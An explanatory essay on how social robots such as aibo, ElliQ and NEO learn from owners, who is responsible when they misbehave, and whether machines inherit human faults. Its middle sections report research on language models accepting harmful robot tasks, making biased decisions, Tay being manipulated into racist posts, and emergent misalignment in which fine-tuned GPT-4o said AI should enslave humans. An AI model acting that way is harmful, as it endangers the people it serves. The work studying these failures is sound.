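# Teaching social robots good behaviour, and who is to blame when they misbehave

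## Social robots, how they learn from people, and the terms of the question

A social robot is built to interact with people by following social cues and rules. It may answer when someone speaks, turn towards a person who walks in, or react to a pat on the head. Some social robots also change their behaviour in response to the people they live with, which makes an owner a teacher, whether or not she means to be. But people are inconsistent teachers. They lock up and put things away for months and then stop, often while still thinking they should continue. Can such people train a robot to behave well? If they can't, who should answer for what it does?

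The word "robot" is harder to define than the word "social". Nyholm (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, reports that many researchers hesitate to define it. Those who try usually describe a machine with a body, sensors that detect its surroundings, and actuators (motors and other moving parts) that let it respond in order to perform some task. A Roomba vacuum cleaner fits this definition but isn't social, because it steers around a person much as it steers around a chair. Paro, a robot in the shape of a baby seal, responds to touch in a way that some people find soothing, so it counts as social although it looks nothing like a human. A chatbot on a phone can hold a conversation, but it isn't a robot under this definition because it has no body to act with.

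### What makers claim for ElliQ, aibo and NEO

ElliQ, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, sits on a table and resembles a small lamp with a swivelling head, next to a touch screen. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) profiles an 88-year-old widower in Beacon, New York, who has lived with one for about four years. The robot starts conversations without a command and reminds users to take their medication. It also remembers details about its users, who can ask it to forget those details. *Negotiating independence* (Oitzman and Demaitre, 2026) reports that newer versions also track health care plans. ElliQ is therefore already part of people's medicine routines, though it has no hands and can't put the pills away.

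Sony first released its robot dog, aibo, in 1999. The Straits Times' *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan* (2026) reports that Sony will stop selling the current model in Japan once stocks run out, but will continue to sell it in the United States and repair dogs already in use. Sony built the product around learning from the owner. Its *Getting to know aibo* tells owners that a dog may grow "clingy or wild" depending on how they raise it. Sony's *aibo's personality* adds that a change in the owner's attitude may later shift the dog's personality, so an owner who has raised her dog well might still undo some of that work.

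NEO is a humanoid robot made by 1X for household chores. In *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) offered it at $20,000, or $499 a month, and promised the first American deliveries in 2026. They say that it will arrive able to open doors and fetch things, and that it will learn new skills with use. These are the maker's claims, and few people outside the company have tried the robot. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* still describes NEO as a product on pre-order and treats the delivery dates as plans. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that when journalists got an early look, the robot needed two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and a person in a virtual-reality headset was controlling every movement.

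### Four ways in which people shape a robot

The most direct way to teach a robot is to move its limbs. Sony's *Teaching aibo a trick by moving the front paws* describes how to do this with its robot dog. The owner says "Learn this", and the dog sits and raises its front paws. She presses the paw pads to make the legs go slack, then moves the legs for up to fifteen seconds. When she lets go and says "Show it to me", the dog repeats the movement. If she says "Don't forget", the dog stores it, up to a limit of thirty tricks. This is teaching by demonstration, though aibo does little more than play back a recording. In a more ambitious version, which engineers call imitation learning, they train a system to reproduce a demonstrator's actions.

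Owners can book a 1X employee to guide NEO remotely through a chore it hasn't learned. Jang and colleagues say that the robot learns while the job gets done. SMARTmania adds that owners can steer the robot themselves with a headset and an app, and that each session with an employee improves the base model that all NEOs share. Both details matter for questions of blame. Because the model is shared, a demonstration in one kitchen may change what a robot does in another, where nobody has met the demonstrator.

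People also demonstrate without meaning to. The psychologist Bertram Malle, in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), proposed that robots could learn norms roughly as small children do, by noticing what people regularly do and then how others react when somebody breaks the pattern. A severe reaction means the rule is strict, while a mild one or none means it is only a convenience. Malle thought that computers could learn the regular patterns, but that judging the strength of people's reactions would be harder. If someone who lives alone breaks her own rule, nobody is there to object, so a robot that learned this way would treat even a strict rule as a convenience.

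Today's products do much less than this. Sony says aibo learns faces by seeing them often, with no help from the owner. Jang and colleagues promise that NEO will gain new skills with use, but they don't say it will copy an evening routine just from watching one.

Owners can use reward and correction to shape behaviour that the robot already shows. In Sony's *Touching aibo*, petting the head, back or chin counts as a compliment and a tap on the back as a scolding. Sony's *aibo's growth and change* advises owners to "teach it a lesson" when the dog gets into mischief. An older manual, Sony's *Learning, Teaching what is good and what is bad (breeding)*, says that repeated praise makes an earlier model's current behaviour more frequent and repeated scolding makes it less frequent.

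A training penalty has that second effect. It is a negative number or signal that makes a learning system less likely to repeat an action. Sony also tells owners in its newer guide that unkind words may leave the dog "hurt and depressed". That is a much bigger claim, and it doesn't have to be true for a penalty to work. A counter that goes down when someone taps a sensor is enough to make a behaviour rarer.

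This channel also has a practical weakness, because it works only when somebody is there and reacts. An owner who forgets to lock a door will probably also forget to correct a robot that left it unlocked.

Much of what people say to robots teaches them nothing, even though spoken and written instruction looks like the easiest way to teach them. Most of the entries in Sony's *Examples of the phrases that aibo can understand* are commands. "Sit down" makes the robot dog sit, but doesn't change how it behaves afterwards. NEO's owners can give it a list of chores and a time to do them, which comes closer to a standing rule. Malle points out that most rules hold in the setting where someone states them and not necessarily elsewhere, so a robot that stores a rule must also work out where it applies. If an owner says "lock the cupboard every evening" and one evening leaves the door open herself,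 the robot can't tell from the instruction whether the rule still holds, because she may have forgotten or changed her mind.

The last way robots learn from people is through recordings and writing by people who never meet them. Malle thought the only way to show a robot enough human behaviour, short of years of home life, was to have it watch the vast stock of human film and television, with people helping to sort what it saw. Companies now do something like this on a large scale, mostly to teach movement and language, not morals. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, 2026) describes ElliQ as a robot built on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of human writing to produce likely next words. In a press release, 1X (2026) announced a model for NEO that is trained first on internet-scale video and then on data from robots. The Robot Report gives a commercial reason for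 this approach. Human operators can collect robot data only so fast, and 1X wants NEO to gather its own.

Some evidence of how much this channel contributes comes from the robotics company Figure, which tested its Helix 2.5 system on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in thirty homes that the robot had never entered. With earlier training on a dataset of human behaviour, the robot completed the whole task in 56% of trials. An otherwise similar model without that training did so in 9%. These are Figure's own numbers, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that no independent reviewers have checked them. They also measure only competence, so they don't show whether a robot that learned to fold towels from thousands of people also picked up their carelessness.

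### Learning before the sale and learning in the home

When a robot learns matters a great deal because it affects who can control the learning. Figure used a fixed version of Helix 2.5 in its test homes, without adapting it to each house, so the robot's good and bad behaviour there came from Figure and the people in Figure's data. By contrast, an aibo robot dog is sold without the trick and learns it entirely from the person who holds its paws.

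Most robots that learn will fall somewhere between these two. NEO arrives with a model that 1X trained, learns from guided sessions in the house, and then gets software updates that draw on sessions in other people's houses. SMARTmania reports that owners can decline to share their data, and that 1X blocks cooking entirely at the start. A maker can therefore prevent some behaviour regardless of what people teach the robot.

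Makers use the word "learning" both for storing a fact, such as that the user takes a white pill at eight, and for a change in what the robot tends to do, such as becoming less likely to lock a door. The trouble with bad teachers comes mainly from the second kind of learning.

### Habit, and three senses of "responsible"

A habit is a settled tendency to act in a certain way, acquired by repetition. Giovagnoli and Basti (2020), in *Workshop*, trace the idea from Aristotle, who used it to explain virtue, through Aquinas to the American philosopher John Dewey. Aquinas distinguished a habit from a bare capacity, since a person can be able to lock a door without being disposed to lock it. Dewey stressed that earlier activity shapes a habit, and that the habit keeps operating while a person is busy with something else. Giovagnoli and Basti also credit Aristotle with the idea that habit makes an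 action regular by sparing people effort. This makes habits useful, but it also means people hardly notice when one starts to deteriorate.

A robot can have a habit under this definition, which requires a tendency and a history of repetition but not understanding. Virtue in Aristotle's sense requires more, because a virtuous person chooses the right act knowingly and for its own sake.

"Responsible" has three senses that people often confuse. Someone is causally responsible for a harm if what they did, or failed to do, helped bring it about. Someone is morally responsible for an act if it is appropriate to praise or blame them for it. Someone is legally responsible, or liable, for a harm if they have a legal duty to compensate for it, and they may have this duty without being morally at fault.

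A driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail is causally responsible for the crash that follows. Whether he has to pay for it depends on the law where he lives, but it would be unfair to blame him.

Companies already try to limit their liability in advance. In its *Notes on use*, Sony warns that aibo may fall or collide with things and injure someone, and says that it "assumes no liability for any damage or loss" that results. Nyholm discusses an imagined case in which a care robot gives an elderly woman bad advice about what to wear, and she falls ill. When her family complains, the company points to small print that denies all blame. A company can use small print to try to limit what it owes, but not to make itself blameless. The opposite worry is that nobody may be to blame. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where someone seems to deserve blame for a harm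 but nobody meets the conditions for it.

### The medicine cupboard

In an invented case, an owner teaches her household robot to lock the medicine cupboard every evening. She keeps to the habit herself for months, then gets careless and often leaves the cupboard open, though she would still say, if asked, that it should be locked. The robot is still learning from her, and it stops locking the cupboard. One evening a visiting child opens it and swallows some pills.

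No robot on sale is known to work quite like this. The case combines ElliQ's role in the medicine routine, NEO's hands, aibo's sensitivity to its owner's behaviour, and the kind of learning by observation that Malle described. Such a combination seems a plausible next step.

How quickly such a robot would go wrong depends on a choice that the owner never sees. Suppose the robot keeps an estimate of how often she leaves the cupboard locked, and locks it only while the estimate is above one half. Each evening it updates the estimate like this:

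new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × tonight

Here "tonight" is 1 if she locked the cupboard and 0 if she didn't. After ninety good evenings the estimate is practically 1. If she then leaves the cupboard open five evenings out of seven, the estimate will on average drop below one half in about twelve evenings. If the robot instead gives every evening since the first the same weight, the same lapse takes 210 evenings, or thirty weeks, to have that effect. And if the engineers had put the cupboard off limits to learning, as 1X did with cooking, the robot would never have stopped. The numbers are made up, but how the robot responds to a lapse does depend on its design.

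The story involves four parties: the owner, the robot's maker, the company that supplied the robot's model, and the robot, which left the cupboard unlocked. The owner is a teacher, a term for anyone whose conduct, feedback or instructions change how the robot behaves. She taught the robot once on purpose and once by accident. The maker decided that the robot should go on learning in the home, and how fast. Maker and supplier are both designers, a term for anyone who builds the robot or its model, or who sets what it may learn. Some robots already combine models from two companies. eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* describes NEO's software as a mix of OpenAI's models and 1X's own.

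All four are causally responsible to some degree, but knowing this does little to answer three other questions. Could the owner have taught the robot better, given that she was going to lapse? Does it make sense to blame or punish the robot? Who is accountable for the harm to the child?

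## The argument that robots inherit human faults

Could the owner of the medicine cupboard have taught her robot better? A pessimist would answer that she couldn't have, and that nobody else could either, because people pass on their faults along with everything else they teach. The argument goes like this:

1. Robots learn how to behave from human conduct.
2. Human conduct is faulty, even by the standards that people themselves hold.
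3. A system that learns from conduct reproduces the faults in it.
4. So robots that people teach will be faulty.

The conclusion is vague. On a modest reading, a robot that learns from people will pick up some of their faults unless someone corrects them, which is a job for the owner and the maker. On a bleak reading, people can't teach a robot to behave well at all. If that is true, companies should probably stop selling robots that learn at home.

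### What people do and what they think they should do

The term "human conduct" is too broad. Social psychologists, following Robert Cialdini, distinguish descriptive norms, what people in a group usually do, from injunctive norms, what they think people should do. For example, most visitors to a park might drop litter even though nearly all of them think nobody should.

In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition of a social norm, people prefer to follow the rule on condition that they believe most others follow it and most others think they ought to. So if the owner's teenage son keeps finding the cupboard open, he may stop locking it too, even though everyone in the house still approves of the rule. A robot that leaves the cupboard open gives him one more reason to think that nobody bothers to lock it.

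The two kinds of norm differ once a habit lapses. While the owner kept her habit, her behaviour matched her opinion of what should be done. After the lapse, she locks the cupboard two evenings in seven (29%), but would still say that it should be locked on all seven. A robot that learns from her behaviour will end up with an estimate near 0.29, while one that learns from her answers would estimate 1. The robot cannot tell from her behaviour alone that the other five evenings were mistakes.

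The first premise is true only if it means that robots learn partly, not entirely, from conduct. Even aibo responds to scolding, which shows what its owner disapproves of. The writing and film used to train larger models also contain many examples of people telling one another how to behave. A pessimist could reply that speaking and scolding are conduct too. That's fair, but then "conduct" includes people's statements of their standards, and it is no longer obvious that a robot that learns from conduct must learn people's lapses.

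The second premise, that people fall short of their own standards, is easy to support. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites American research in which drivers were less likely to stop for Black pedestrians, who waited 32% longer to cross as a result. Presumably most of those drivers would have rejected the rule "stop less often for Black people" if asked.

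But this premise also helps the other side. If someone's conduct is faulty by her own standards, those standards must be better than her conduct. What she says and what she objects to would then offer better teaching material than what she does, and a designer could try to use it.

A serious objection to relying on people's standards is that people can faithfully keep bad ones. White Americans broadly supported racial segregation for much of the country's history, and a robot that learned what they thought right would have learned to segregate. Or suppose the owner always acts on her convictions, and locks away her elderly father's painkillers because she thinks he complains too much. The robot could learn her conduct and convictions perfectly, and her father would still be in pain.

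People also misjudge what those around them think. In the 1990s the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that many college students disliked heavy drinking but wrongly believed that few of their classmates did. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A robot that watched these students at parties, or asked them about drinking in front of their friends, would record a norm that many of them privately disliked.

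Norms also change, sometimes within a few weeks, as when Europeans largely stopped shaking hands in 2020. A robot that saw the first few people refuse a hand couldn't have told from that alone whether they were being rude or the rule was changing. No single learning speed is right for every case, because the cupboard robot that gives heavy weight to recent evenings would have learned the new greeting quickly but would also quickly learn its owner's carelessness.

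### Evidence that machines copy people's faults

Researchers can test the third premise, that a system reproduces the faults in what it learns from. The best-known early case, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, was an accident. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016, hoping that it would pick up casual conversation from the people who wrote to it. Users sent it racist and sexist messages, Tay posted similar ones, and Microsoft took it down within about a day. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users, which leaves open whether it should have expected one.

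Tay is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The chatbot made some of its worst posts because users told it to repeat their words, which hardly counts as learning. The users were also trying to corrupt it, whereas the owner of the cupboard is only careless.

Later studies looked at faults that nobody had deliberately taught. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues summarise an earlier study, *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (2022), in which Hundt and others tested an existing robot algorithm built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions. The algorithm picked out images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races, and women as "doctors" less often than men. A robot that uses such a model to find a doctor will sometimes fail to recognise a woman as one.

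Azeem and colleagues then ran a broader test of their own on large language models ("LLM" in their title). The *International Journal of Social Robotics* has since published it, as King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) reports. No physical robot took part. The researchers wrote half-finished sentences of the kind that a robot's planning software might ask a model to complete, together with a short list of possible endings. In one of them an office cleaning robot has to predict whether a room is clean, acceptable or dirty, given a description of its occupant. A robot that works this way takes the ending to which the model assigns the highest probability:

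chosen action = the option *l* for which p(*l* | *i*) is largest

*i* is the text the model has to complete. The researchers read the probabilities directly from two models, GPT-3.5 and the much smaller Mistral 7B, and changed only the description of the person.

GPT-3.5 usually gave "dirty" a probability near zero, but gave it at least 0.8 for a child, a teenager, a person with ADHD or someone described as "Gypsy". The word "Romani" did not have the same effect, although it refers to the same people. The way people use the two words could explain that difference, since many Romani people regard "Gypsy" as a slur, but no fact about anyone's room could. This is strong evidence that the fault came from human language.

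Mistral 7B chose "disgust" as the expression a robot should show to Iraqi, Christian, Muslim and Jewish people. In every case but one, GPT-3.5 favoured asking a non-disabled person to cook dinner over a disabled person, whether or not the disability affected cooking.

Other results are harder to explain as copied prejudice. When asked whom a rescue robot should help, GPT-3.5 gave low priority to white people, able-bodied people and cisgender men and women, the reverse of what ordinary prejudice would predict. Azeem and colleagues note that the pattern reflects the known vulnerability of disadvantaged groups in disasters. If the model learned this from what people write about disasters, it picked up their concern about unfairness as well as their prejudices.

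The test also put each person's group into the sentence and forced a choice, and the researchers acknowledge that a sensible designer might do neither. They wanted to know what would happen if developers let such details in, either deliberately or because a camera or a conversation supplied them. A robot can receive these details without looking for them. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) gives the example of a robot that uses a model to choose a route through a building. The request to the model can contain a person's name, age and ethnicity along with the destination, and the personal details can make the choice of route unfair.

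In a separate experiment, Azeem and colleagues gave four chatbots a list that included 31 harmful tasks for a robot and asked whether each task was acceptable. HuggingChat, which ran Meta's Llama 2, accepted ten of the harmful tasks. ChatGPT accepted eight, Google's Gemini three and Microsoft's Copilot one. All four accepted moving a disabled person's mobility aid out of reach without permission. ChatGPT and HuggingChat both rejected "sexual predation" under that name but accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every fifteen minutes.

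That last result partly resembles the owner's lapse, since in both cases the behaviour is wrong even though the stated rule is fine. But the owner knows that an open cupboard breaks her rule, while the chatbots apparently failed to match the description of an act to its name.

The researchers called a system unsafe if it failed even once. This is a reasonable standard for a machine that can act physically, but it means that "every model failed" doesn't distinguish one failure from ten. They also ran each version of the test only once, on chatbots available in December 2023, so the counts are weak evidence of how a current model would do.

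### Tests where the copying breaks down

A better test of inheritance is to take a human fault that researchers have already measured and check whether machines share it. Yoldas and colleagues did this with the drivers' bias. They studied self-driving cars, not household robots, but the general-purpose models they tested are similar to those that roboticists use.

The researchers took 3,157 written descriptions of real traffic scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They added a detail to each, such as the pedestrian's gender, ethnicity or disability, and then tested whether four language models would have the car stop. Three of the models, including GPT-4o, nearly always output yes. The fourth, Qwen-3, output yes for 92% of pedestrians whose gender was unstated, 61% of women and only 10% of people described as paralysed.

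Bias was harder to test with photographs, because nobody has pairs of street photographs that differ only in the pedestrian's skin colour. Yoldas and colleagues therefore asked each vision model to classify the pedestrian and, separately, to decide whether to stop. They used only scenes in which the same model had judged that the pedestrian meant to cross and that the car had to stop. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the people it classed as fair-skinned and none of those it classed as dark-skinned, which matches the direction of the American drivers' bias. SPHINX showed the opposite pattern, stopping for 20% of those it classed as Black and 10% of those it classed as white. LLaVA-NeXT stopped for half of those it classed as Indian and under 4% of most other groups, which resembles none of the driver biases that the researchers cite.

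The photograph test is less reliable, as they acknowledge, because something else in the scene may have affected the answers. Even so, one of several models had the human fault, and others had faults that seem to be their own. These faults are bad for pedestrians, but the pattern doesn't fit the third premise.

In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) study situations closer to those of household robots. They gave four language models the role of a social robot that has to choose whom to help first. In one scenario, a companion robot must choose between a distressed child and a distressed grandparent. In another, a therapy robot can attend to either three residents with dementia or one. The researchers posed nine such dilemmas in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, using several prompt styles, and collected 57,600 decisions.

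For comparison they used the Moral Machine Experiment, an online survey in which about 2.3 million people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. In each of the four countries that Ng and Kasneci studied, people leaned towards saving the larger group, but some leaned much harder than others. On a scale from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the strongest, Japan scored 0.00 and the United States 0.68. The researchers checked whether each model's choices put the countries in the same order as the survey did:

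τ = (pairs of countries in the same order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means that the orders match completely, and −1 that they are reversed. Across 864 pairs τ was 0.086, so the models barely followed the differences between countries. When choosing between a larger and a smaller group, the model didn't distinguish between countries in 93 of 192 sets of runs, usually because it picked the larger group every time. GPT-4o mostly helped a homeless patient before a CEO in the care scenario, but it almost always put the higher-status person first in the service scenarios.

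A robot that always helps the larger group has only a rigid version of one of the local population's moral habits. This may not be a fault. Ng and Kasneci treat the survey as a description of what people prefer, not what is right, and a robot may be better for failing to copy a country's preference for high-status people. Their dilemmas were also text on a screen, and people's views about fatal crashes may not apply to a queue for therapy.

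### When one bad lesson produces other faults

Copying also fails to explain a case that should worry designers more. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on several thousand examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't warn the user. The examples contained no opinions about people or politics. Afterwards the model sometimes responded to questions unrelated to code by recommending dangerous acts or saying that AI should enslave humans. About a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions were disturbing in this way. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a later version of the work in 2026.

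In one comparison, they repeated the training with insecure code but changed the requests so that the user said the code was for a computer security class. The wider bad behaviour didn't appear. Apparently, that behaviour depended on whether the examples suggested that the assistant was deceiving someone or helping with a lesson.

*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) extends the concern to systems that take in images as well as text, as a household robot must. Applying these experiments to the medicine cupboard would still be a big leap. Betley's team used thousands of examples that all taught the same behaviour, while the owner supplies examples from a few dozen evenings, some good and some bad, with no sign of malice. But the result does show that a designer can't assume a robot's faults will be limited to its teacher's.

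The third premise therefore needs rewording. A system that learns from faulty conduct may well become faulty, but it may avoid some of its teachers' faults and develop others they never had.

### Delphi and the charge of imitating the majority

If people's behaviour is a poor example to learn from, designers could train a system on people's moral judgements instead. In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington trained a system called Delphi on about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Users could type in an act and get a verdict. Delphi labelled killing a bear as wrong, but killing a bear to save your child as okay.

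In the terms used above, Delphi learns an injunctive norm. If people agree that medicine shouldn't be left within a child's reach, it doesn't matter how often they leave it there. This deals with the owner's lapse, but not with standards that are themselves bad. Users of the public demonstration soon got racist and sexist verdicts from Delphi.

Critics argued that Delphi reduces ethics to imitating the majority. Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, make the same argument in detail against the Moral Machine, and most of it applies to any system that learns right and wrong from a survey. Designers agree that such a system must avoid bias even when most of the people surveyed are biased, so they already believe that what is right doesn't depend on what most people say. They face the same difficulty when they choose whom to ask. If they exclude sadists, they have made a moral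 judgement before collecting any data, and if they include them, they have to explain why those answers should count.

Génova and colleagues also object that a system of this kind can't justify its verdicts, because the only support for its formula is that it fits the answers people gave. They ask how parents would react to a school that told children to imitate the majority.

Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes moral judgements and has no authority over them. In the 2025 journal version, they present it as a system that predicts the judgements of American participants, and concede that it is biased and has learned little about other cultures. They also argue that AI systems already affect morally important choices, so giving them no moral training isn't neutral. They suggest combining what a system learns from people's judgements with principles set by designers to get more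 reliable results. They take this idea of combining the two from the philosopher John Rawls.

The reply describes Delphi adequately, but it is less convincing once someone connects such a system to a robot, because a robot that acts on predictions of what people would approve of is using those predictions as rules.

How much this matters depends on the case. Almost everyone rightly thinks that pills should be kept out of a child's reach, so a robot that followed the majority would lock the cupboard. The majority is a much worse guide to whether the owner's father should have his painkillers, especially if most people in the survey have never been in constant pain. Génova and colleagues accept that robots may learn to do the right thing, but they deny that this amounts to being good.

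### Why the bleak reading fails

Systems that learned from roughly the same mass of human writing differ in how badly they behave, so faults do not pass unavoidably from people to machines. Copilot accepted one harmful task while HuggingChat accepted ten, and GPT-4o stopped for nearly every pedestrian while Qwen-3 failed to stop for many. The developers' choice of human data, or what they did after collecting it, seems to have made a large difference.

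Small changes by the researchers also helped. When Azeem's team asked the chatbots to judge whether each task was acceptable, as well as how difficult it was, the share of wrong answers fell from about a fifth to about an eighth. The driving models stopped more often, on average, when the text gave no details about who the pedestrian was. Ng and Kasneci got their most consistent improvement by adding examples of local moral tendencies to the prompt, although merely telling a model to reason step by step could make it worse. None of these changes solves the problem, but the bleak reading implies that they shouldn't help at all.

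A pessimist can answer that whoever makes the corrections is also human. Alexander and Li (2026) provide good evidence for this worry in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*. They asked 500 people to choose which biased decisions by AI agents most deserved further review. Across 8,010 choices, participants often took a difference in treatment as a sign of some real trait of the group, and used their own stereotypes to judge whether the trait was plausible. People who share a prejudice are bad at spotting it in a machine. They may not even look for it, because people tend to think of machine learning models as more objective than humans. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) points out this tendency and recommends that developers keep checking what a robot has learned for as long as it is in use.

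However, a corrector doesn't have to be faultless. It is enough that her mistakes differ from the teacher's. Suppose that the owner leaves the cupboard open on five evenings out of seven, and that someone who checks it misses an open door one time in five. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the cupboard stays open all night on

5/7 × 1/5 = 1/7

of evenings, or about once a week instead of five times. If the checker overlooks the door on exactly the evenings when the owner does, because both are tired after the same long days, the check achieves much less. Shared stereotypes are worse still, because a check by someone with the same stereotype may catch almost nothing.

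The modest reading still holds, though some of the robot's faults may be new. There are also two kinds of bad teacher. The owner who forgets the cupboard sets a poor example but has good judgement, so she could correct the robot herself if it asked her. Her judgement is wrong too when it comes to her father's painkillers, so somebody else would have to notice the mistake.

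## Whether a robot can learn to behave better than its teacher

The owner of the medicine cupboard has good judgement but a bad habit. A robot could behave better than she does by learning from her judgement, or by copying her habit without the slips. How likely either outcome is depends on how the robot learns from the evenings it observes.

The simplest way for a robot to learn is to copy its teacher. Suppose she leaves the cupboard open on 30 of 100 evenings. A robot that matches her frequencies also leaves it open 30% of the time. A robot that copies her most common action locks it every evening, so it is more reliable than its teacher even though it learned only from her behaviour. But if she starts leaving the cupboard open on 60 of 100 evenings, the first robot also leaves it open 60% of the time, and the second never locks it.

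Occasional slips can average out, but a fault that shows up most of the time becomes permanent. Adding more teachers doesn't change this. If three owners each leave their cupboards open on 30% of evenings, independently of one another, at least two of them do so on about 22% of evenings, so a robot that follows the majority each evening would do slightly better than any one owner. If each owner leaves the cupboards open on 60% of evenings, the majority does so on about 65%, and the robot does worse than any one owner.

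### Chess players and the wisdom of crowds

The best-known demonstration that a model can outperform the people it imitates comes from chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained several models to predict the next move in games people had played on Lichess. They trained each model only on games between players below a certain rating and did not give it the rules.

Such a model gives every possible move a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as it predicts a human would. Near 0, it almost always plays the most likely move. The two cupboard robots differ in the same way.

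With the temperature near 0, the models trained on chess players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. Weak players blunder in different ways, so no single blunder is as common as the sensible move. Lowering the temperature raised the expected chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions, probably those where a human would have made a losing mistake.

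The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in this way. They found less variety in the stronger players' moves, which fits this explanation. They also proved that if each teacher is equally likely to supply each example, a model that chooses each action as often as its teachers do can't beat the best of them, because its expected score is the average of theirs.

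In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional facts and simulated 100 experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on what the experts wrote answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This worked because the wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities, so the right answer was usually the most common one even though most experts got it wrong.

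A robot will find it much harder to overcome its teacher's mistakes about the cupboard, because the cupboard is either locked or open, so every mistake is the same. Abreu and colleagues also point out that real people often have the same misconceptions. Even then, a model can do better than its teachers if people write more about what they know. Pharmacists presumably write more than other people about how to store pills, so a robot trained on a lot of human writing might learn the right rule from them. A robot that learns only from its owner doesn't have this advantage.

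A teacher's own performance is also a poor guide to how well others learn from her, at least once her failures are removed. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compared language models as teachers of smaller models, on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. The researchers kept only successful attempts, about 8,100 from each teacher on the same tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the worst of the teachers at solving the tasks but produced the best students. This is encouraging for the owner, whose good evenings may still be good lessons. But somebody has to decide which of her evenings were good, whereas a computer can check automatically whether a command worked.

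### Small mistakes that add up

A robot that copies a flawless teacher may still behave worse than the teacher, because one mistake can lead to another, which engineers call compounding error. To lock a cupboard, for example, the robot must find the door, push it shut and turn the key. If it knocks over a bottle on the way, it is in a situation its teacher never showed it, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

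In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell calculated how bad this can get. Suppose that a task has T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1 depending on how badly it goes, and that the robot departs from what its teacher would do with probability ε per step, measured in the situations the teacher gets into. Then

robot's total cost ≤ teacher's total cost + T²ε

With an error rate of 0.01 and 20 steps, the bound on the extra cost is 0.01 × 20² = 4, out of a possible 20. The number of steps is squared because the robot has 20 chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to 20 steps.

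Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The robot makes an attempt, and the teacher marks what she would have done at each point. The engineers add her answers to the training data, train the robot again and repeat the process. The robot now gets lessons about the fallen bottle, because its own attempts produce fallen bottles. The bound becomes

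robot's total cost ≤ teacher's total cost + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. When mistakes are easy to put right, u is about 1, and the extra cost is about 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. The comparison with 4 is rough. The full result for DAgger has a further constant term, and ε now measures mistakes in the situations the robot gets itself into, which may be harder.

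These are worst-case bounds. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that plain copying can avoid the squared term. It helps to penalise the robot heavily for giving a low probability to what the teacher did, and to use one policy throughout instead of a separate one for each step. This result assumes a teacher who always does the same thing in the same situation. If the teacher acts partly at random, the squared term can return unless mistakes are easy to recover from. The owner is clearly closer to this second kind of teacher.

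Imitation is harder to learn from when the task involves physical movement, because an arm can be off by any fraction of a millimetre, while a chess move comes from a short list. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some physical tasks errors grow exponentially with the number of steps, and that longer demonstrations don't help. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), engineers can't avoid this by changing the learning procedure alone. The paper studies two other changes, having the robot commit to short sequences of movements and deliberately varying the demonstrations.

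A robotics competition entry shows why variation in the teacher's demonstrations helps. In *Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (2026), a robot had to learn from a teacher how to put a peg into a slot. The teacher always grasped the peg exactly where it planned to, but the robot's grasps were a few millimetres off, and it then pressed the peg down 6 to 13 mm away from a slot that allowed only 4 mm of error. It had never seen an off-centre peg, so it had never seen one corrected. The engineers therefore varied the teacher's grasp by up to 6 mm and added demonstrations of recovery. They also had the teacher take over from the robot partway through, so that the lessons included mistakes the robot actually made.

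Someone who forgets to lock the cupboard, then remembers at ten o'clock and gets out of bed to do it, could be a better teacher in this one respect than someone who never forgets. The robot can learn from the forgetful teacher what to do about an open door.

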